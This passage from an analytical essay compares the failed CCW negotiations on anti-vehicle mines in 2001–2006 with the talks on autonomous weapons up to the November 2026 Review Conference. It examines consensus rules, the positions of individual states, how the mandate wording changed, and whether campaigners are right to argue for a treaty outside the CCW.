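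Delegates from more than 50 states heard these findings at the informal meeting of November 2015. Researchers from SIPRI and the demining centre presented the casualty data, while Afghanistan's mission and the UN's mine-clearance service described conditions in particular countries. Some participants, whom the meeting report does not name, objected that the campaign was an attempt to weaken the armed forces of certain countries. They blamed the harm on "irresponsible" use by armed groups and by states outside Amended Protocol II. The new data could not show whether this blame was justified, because it is hard to tell from an explosion what kind of mine caused it and harder to tell who laid it. Pakistan had also argued in 2006 that civil-war casualties would continue even if the mines were detectable and short-lived, and more casualty figures do not rebut that argument.

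The meeting also heard replies to some of the older military and technical objections:

- Russia had argued that mines must be hard for the enemy to find. Brigadier William Sowry, the head of Australia's defence staff in London, said that armies usually prefer to break through a minefield quickly with machines, so undetectable mines have limited military value.
- Russia had also proposed better detectors in place of redesigned mines. The HALO Trust found ground-penetrating radar increasingly effective, but expensive and unsuitable for some terrain.
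- China had objected to the cost of self-destructing mines. Colin King, a weapons specialist, said that cheap electronics of the kind used in mobile phones were now available and that armies could fit new fuzes to old stocks.

King conceded that self-destruct mechanisms can malfunction in combat conditions that no test reproduces, and the objectors also used this point. He considered self-deactivation the most reliable safeguard.

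None of this appears to have changed Russia's position. At the annual meeting in November 2019, it said that describing anti-vehicle mines as a particular humanitarian threat was not "in keeping with reality" (Acheson 2019, *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?*). Belarus rejected "arbitrary restrictions" on mines that states used to protect their sovereignty. Russia had taken essentially the same position thirteen years earlier, when much less data was available, which suggests that the lack of evidence was never its main reason for refusing.

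### From the Review Conference of 2016 to that of 2026

The hosts of the 2015 meeting hoped that the Fifth Review Conference would take up anti-vehicle mines. Instead, the conference's first decision, in December 2016, created a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, as the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) recalls. Governments' later requests suggest that neither this conference nor the Sixth Review Conference in 2021 created such a group for mines. According to Acheson, the draft report of the 2019 meeting did not mention the mine issue or list it on the agenda for 2020, although most of the states that spoke on the subject had expressed concern.

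At the parties' annual meeting in November 2025, disputes over procedure took up the time for general statements, so Ireland submitted its speech in writing. In its *Working paper* (2025), Ireland asked for expert discussions on anti-vehicle mines and complained that "misuse of the practice of consensus" was blocking debate on several subjects.

Governments repeated such requests at the preparatory committee for the Review Conference of 16 to 20 November 2026. The United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), records the opening debate. Norway hoped for "a framework for sustained attention" to the mines. Ireland again asked for expert discussions, Austria asked for deeper work, and Italy and the European Union asked to keep the subject on the agenda. New Zealand called it "unfinished business from two decades ago"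 but proposed only continued dialogue on practical ways to reduce the risk.

Nobody in that debate called for a protocol on anti-vehicle mines. The United States, which had begun the effort, did not mention the mines. Russia did not address them directly, but it complained of humanitarian concerns that were "very often invented" and said full compliance with existing law was the answer. The plan for the November conference gave one of its two main committees to autonomous weapons, so anti-vehicle mines would presumably have to share the other committee's time with the rest of the CCW's subjects.

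### Why no outside treaty on anti-vehicle mines followed

No government has had to explain why it did not organise such a treaty, so the reasons must partly be inferred. The clearest evidence concerns the United States. According to Fihn and Harrison, it told the 2006 conference that it would not start a separate process on mines and that national declarations would be more useful. It had criticised Norway for leaving the CCW and could hardly do the same. Australia, another supporter of the mine rules, also called the CCW the right framework for them.

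Practical considerations also supported this preference. The sponsors wanted technical limits on a weapon that armies would keep using, and the limits mattered most for countries with large stocks of older mines. Russia, China and Pakistan would almost certainly not have joined a treaty negotiated outside the forum. The 25 states behind the 2006 joint declaration had already adopted the limits as national policy. A treaty among them would have made those promises harder to abandon but would probably have changed few minefields.

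Campaigners had other priorities. In 2003 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines adopted an action plan, reproduced by Reaching Critical Will, that concentrated on winning members for the Mine Ban Treaty and getting them to comply. The plan did not propose a treaty on anti-vehicle mines, but it called for an agreed reading of the existing treaty's definitions and named Denmark, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom as "problem countries". The campaign was probably trying, in part, to bring anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuzes under the existing ban. If so, it was at odds with several of the governments that sponsored the CCW proposal. In their closing speeches at the 2006 conference, the campaign groups spoke mostly about cluster munitions.

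The accepted military value of anti-vehicle mines made a ban harder to propose. Participants at the 2015 meeting noted that armed forces were reluctant to give the mines up, and the ICRC, which favoured new rules, had not called for prohibition. The European Union still described them as legitimate weapons in 2026. The Ottawa and Oslo processes had both begun with a call for governments to accept a ban as the goal, and few governments wanted to ban anti-vehicle mines. But military value cannot be the whole explanation. The Cluster Munition Coalition pointed out in 2006 that two thirds of the states ready to negotiate on cluster munitions had stocks of them.

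Some governments were willing to take other subjects outside the CCW. Norway led the separate process on cluster munitions. Austria and Ireland later started one on explosive weapons in populated areas, and 90 states had endorsed the resulting political declaration by late 2025. But in 2026 all three countries were still asking the CCW to discuss anti-vehicle mines.

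## Autonomous weapons talks to November 2026 and the argument from the mine talks

The CCW parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013, seven years after failing to agree on anti-vehicle mines. At their annual meeting, they told the chair to convene experts to discuss the technology. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, these experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The Fifth Review Conference then created the Group of Governmental Experts, which has held the talks ever since.

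By the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, most parties wanted binding rules. Human Rights Watch names Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among those that refused them. The parties settled for a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The group lost two of the five days of its next session, in March 2022, because Russia would not accept the agenda.

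In November 2023 the parties gave the group a more specific task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the nature of that instrument (United Nations, 2025). This was the group's first three-year mandate, according to the Dutch government's statement in Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

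According to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the agreed elements cover weapons that identify, select and attack targets without an operator intervening. States should use these weapons under responsible human command, limit the kinds of target and the duration and area of use, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and excessive trust in the machine. People remain responsible for any attack.

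The ICRC objected that the group had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law and had not agreed on the content of any prohibition. It wanted a protocol to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and also those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The second ban had broad support but was not included in the final text. The mine talks had reached a similar point by 2006, with general duties mostly agreed and the real restrictions still in dispute.

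### The Review Conference of November 2026

Governments came to the Seventh Review Conference with three rival plans for the group's next mandate:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the group to negotiate a protocol in 25 days of meetings during 2027. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, describes their proposal.
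- Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of negotiation a year.
- The United States wanted a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031.

The United States argued that states could revise a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia had made a similar argument about anti-vehicle mines in 2006, when the United States took the opposite position.

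Supporters of negotiations cited several totals, which measure different things. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the main campaign coalition, Stop Killer Robots, counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and more than 70 that were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text, 66 of them CCW parties. On 22 October, 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to the *Guardian*, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). Midway through the conference, the coalition counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

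The largest count of support comes from the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which voted on 29 October by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The resolution did not specify a binding instrument, so probably fewer than 163 states support a treaty.

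The conference opened on 16 November and immediately ran into trouble, because Russia blocked the agenda. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week, but by Thursday evening every operative part of it was in square brackets, the UN's way of marking disputed text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the last night:

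1. On Friday afternoon the text provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
2. This became a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the same thing without the presumption.
3. At about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
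4. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and attributes the last change to Russia, whose head of delegation reportedly had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Løvold also blames the United States, but only for weakening the text earlier in the week. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. In The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said only that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The final document does not name any country that objected.

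Under the new mandate, the group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the parties' annual meeting in 2028. It must consider how existing humanitarian law applies, what would help states follow it, and whether the law needs further development. It must also recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group works and adopts its report by consensus, so one state can block that recommendation, and could object again when the annual meeting decides.

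Reactions depended on what people compared the result with. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that it could be viewed less favourably. Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes both.

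### The new mandate and the mine mandate of 2005

The verbs in these mandates look interchangeable, but delegations spent most of a night on one of them.

| Mandate | Subject | The group's task |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Anti-vehicle mines | Consider all proposals "with the aim of elaborating appropriate recommendations" |
| 2021 | Autonomous weapons | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
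| 2023 | Autonomous weapons | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | Autonomous weapons | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The 2021 mandate on autonomous weapons hardly went further than the 2005 mandate on mines. The 2026 mandate uses the same verb as both but gives it a different object. The mine group could have fulfilled its mandate by recommending more discussion, whereas the current group is supposed to produce a text.

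The missing word "negotiate" may matter less than the campaigners fear. The coordinator of the mine talks produced most of a draft treaty without any authority to negotiate one, and a stronger verb would not have settled the dispute over what should be binding. But a government's willingness to stay up until 3:30 a.m. to remove the word gives the others some evidence of its intentions.

### The argument from the mine talks and the people who make it

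Written out in full, the argument for leaving the CCW goes roughly like this:

1. By 2006 the mine negotiators had a detailed text and five years of work behind them, and few states openly opposed binding rules.
2. Those few states stopped the protocol because the CCW works by consensus.
3. The talks on autonomous weapons follow the same practice, and a few states, again including Russia, refuse binding rules.
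4. More time and a better text will not change those states' minds.
5. So the CCW will not adopt binding law on autonomous weapons.
6. A treaty without those states would still be worth having.
7. So its supporters should negotiate one somewhere else.

Campaigners usually make the argument much more loosely. In *CCW struggles*, an editorial for Reaching Critical Will, Acheson (2021) complained that a handful of parties had ensured that "militarism trumps humanitarianism". The editorial lists anti-vehicle mines, incendiary weapons and autonomous weapons as subjects on which the CCW was then failing, and names Russia and Pakistan as objectors on mines. But its examples of past failures that had led states to leave were anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. In *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*, Varella and Acheson (2023) similarly deplored "the CCW's failure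 to adequately address incendiary weapons, mines, and other issues". Neither piece discusses the negotiations of 2001 to 2006.

Other advocates don't mention anti-vehicle mines. Human Rights Watch's long 2022 report, which makes the fullest case for leaving the CCW, omits them and relies on the treaties banning anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Stop Killer Robots' August 2026 paper also omits anti-vehicle mines. The failed mine talks therefore seem to play a minor part in this campaign, cited in passing by a few people who follow the CCW closely.

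Campaigners understandably prefer to cite anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, because in both cases states left a consensus forum and agreed a treaty outside it. No states left over anti-vehicle mines, and no treaty followed, so that case supports step 5 at most and doesn't support steps 6 and 7.

The mine talks are arguably better evidence about the CCW itself, though, than the popular examples. The CCW adopted binding rules on anti-personnel mines, and its cluster munitions talks had to compete with the Oslo treaty. The talks on anti-vehicle mines failed even though they had no rival treaty.

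### How well the two cases match

Step 4 has a good deal of support. In 2022 Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 states that considered a treaty necessary, and by August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted 130. The two tallies may use different criteria, but the growth is too large for that to explain all of it. Russia's refusal did not change, just as its position on anti-vehicle mines did not change between 2006 and 2019 despite much better data on casualties.

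The objectors have made some concessions on procedure. In about five years, the expert group has moved from possible measures to elements to an instrument. The mine talks made no comparable progress, as the parties went from recommendations in 2005 to discussion in 2006. But the concessions on autonomous weapons all left the legal status open, which is what the dispute is about.

Step 3 is weaker than it looks, because the two groups of objectors are mostly different:

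| State | Binding rules on anti-vehicle mines, 2005 and 2006 | Binding rules on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | Against |
| United States | For, as chief sponsor | Against |
| Israel | Adopted the proposed limits as national policy | Against |
| China | Resisted, citing cost and difficulty | Said in 2023 that it would support a ban on fully autonomous weapons when "conditions are ripe"; abstained in the UN vote of October 2026 |
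| Pakistan and Cuba | Against | For |

Pakistan told the conference in November 2026 that the decision on autonomous weapons would determine the CCW's credibility. Twenty years earlier, Pakistan had defended undetectable mines as critically important. Australia and South Korea, by contrast, supported the mine rules, but in 2021 Acheson listed them among the states that considered new restrictions on autonomous weapons premature.

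No permanent bloc opposes new law on weapons, although Russia alone comes close to consistent opposition. Governments mostly seem to resist rules on weapons that they expect to need. This makes agreement difficult in a consensus forum, since almost any useful weapon will matter to some government. It also means that the American reversal weakens the analogy without helping those who want to stay in the forum. The mine protocol failed even with the United States as its chief sponsor, so a protocol that the United States opposes presumably has worse prospects.

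Protocol V is the better objection to the argument. Russia and the United States accepted it under the same consensus practice, largely because it did not require any state to give up a weapon. A protocol built on the elements of September 2026 might pass for the same reason, since it would mostly tell states how to use autonomous weapons responsibly. But it might not satisfy the states that want prohibitions. Germany, Norway and others turned down a weak compromise on mines in 2006.

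The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a more hopeful precedent, because it banned a weapon before anyone had used it. Acheson made essentially this argument for autonomous weapons in 2021, when some opponents still said such weapons did not exist. By 2026 Stop Killer Robots was reporting their deployment in Ukraine. The mine talks showed that armies are harder to persuade once they have a weapon in the field, so the laser precedent is probably much weaker now.

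### The claim of thirty years without new law

After the conference, the *Guardian* reported that the CCW had passed no new weapons laws in the past 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Paul Hannon, presumably the campaigner who spoke for Mines Action Canada in 2006, similarly wrote in a comment under Løvold's article that the CCW had "achieved nothing of substance since 1995".

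Taken literally, both claims are wrong, because Protocol V is binding and dates from 2003, as Løvold's own October article acknowledges. The *Guardian*'s figure is right only if one leaves out Protocol V and counts from the amended mines protocol of May 1996. There is a case for leaving it out, because it does not restrict any particular weapon. It would be more accurate to say that the CCW has placed no new binding limits on a specific weapon since 1996. That is still a poor record, but the CCW has made some binding law since then, which matters to anyone considering a modest protocol on autonomous weapons.

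### The case for staying and the reply to it

The main reason to stay in the talks is that the countries building these weapons take part in them. In 2024 the Japanese government told the UN that effective rules had to be based on agreement and include the states with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 notes that Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution, as did Japan's ally the United States, and that China abstained. If these countries stayed out of a treaty, it argues, the treaty would bind Japan but not its neighbours. Consensus also prevents governments from being outvoted on national defence, which is presumably one reason the military powers take part at all.

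This argument is serious, but it rests partly on the assumption that states that take part in talks will accept the result. Russia could negotiate for years, weaken the protocol and then decline to join it. Japan would then have a worse treaty, and its neighbours would be as unregulated as before.

Human Rights Watch replies that a strong treaty can influence countries outside it by stigmatising the weapon. More than half of the states that stockpiled cluster munitions took part in the Oslo Process, as did two thirds of producers and users, so leaving the CCW need not mean negotiating only with states that lack the weapons. The organisation also notes that in 2019 the parties endorsed the CCW as "an appropriate framework" for autonomous weapons, not as the only one, and that work there could continue alongside an outside process. States adopted the nuclear ban treaty in 2017 by a vote with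 one against and one abstention, whereas a consensus rule would have let the one opponent block it.

The evidence that stigma influences countries outside a treaty is mixed. Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that many countries that had not joined the cluster munitions treaty were phasing the weapons out, but the treaty did not stop Russia or Ukraine from using them. Autonomous weapons may also be harder to stigmatise. Anyone can photograph an unexploded submunition as evidence, but investigators may not be able to tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person or a program chose its target.

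### The proposal to use Article 8

Stop Killer Robots' August 2026 paper describes how states could get past the objectors without leaving the convention. If the Review Conference could not agree on a negotiating mandate, one or more states could propose a protocol in writing under Article 8. The UN Secretary-General would then have to convene a conference if a majority of the parties, at least 65 of the 128, agreed.

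That number looks attainable. By the coalition's count, 66 parties had already said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text, one more than necessary. However, some of them may not be willing to force a conference on Russia and the United States, and the request would fail if even a few withheld their support. The mine protocol's 30 or so sponsors were well short of a majority. They also had to answer the objection that an existing protocol covered their subject, an objection that would be harder to raise against autonomous weapons.

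The difficulty would come at the conference, because Article 8 does not settle whether a majority can adopt a protocol there. Supporters could cite the 1995 UN legal opinion in favour of voting, but opponents could attend and contest it from the start. Russia's disputes over the agenda took up a lot of time in March 2022 and again in November 2026.

The compromise of November 2026 may also make governments less willing to make a request under Article 8. The coalition presented the article as a fallback in case a conference produced no negotiating mandate, and strictly speaking this one produced none. But the parties agreed to elaborate an instrument by 2028, so a cautious foreign ministry can now say it wants to see the result first. Løvold, ABC News and 日本時事新聞 reported no Article 8 request in their accounts of the conference, though a party can submit one at any time.
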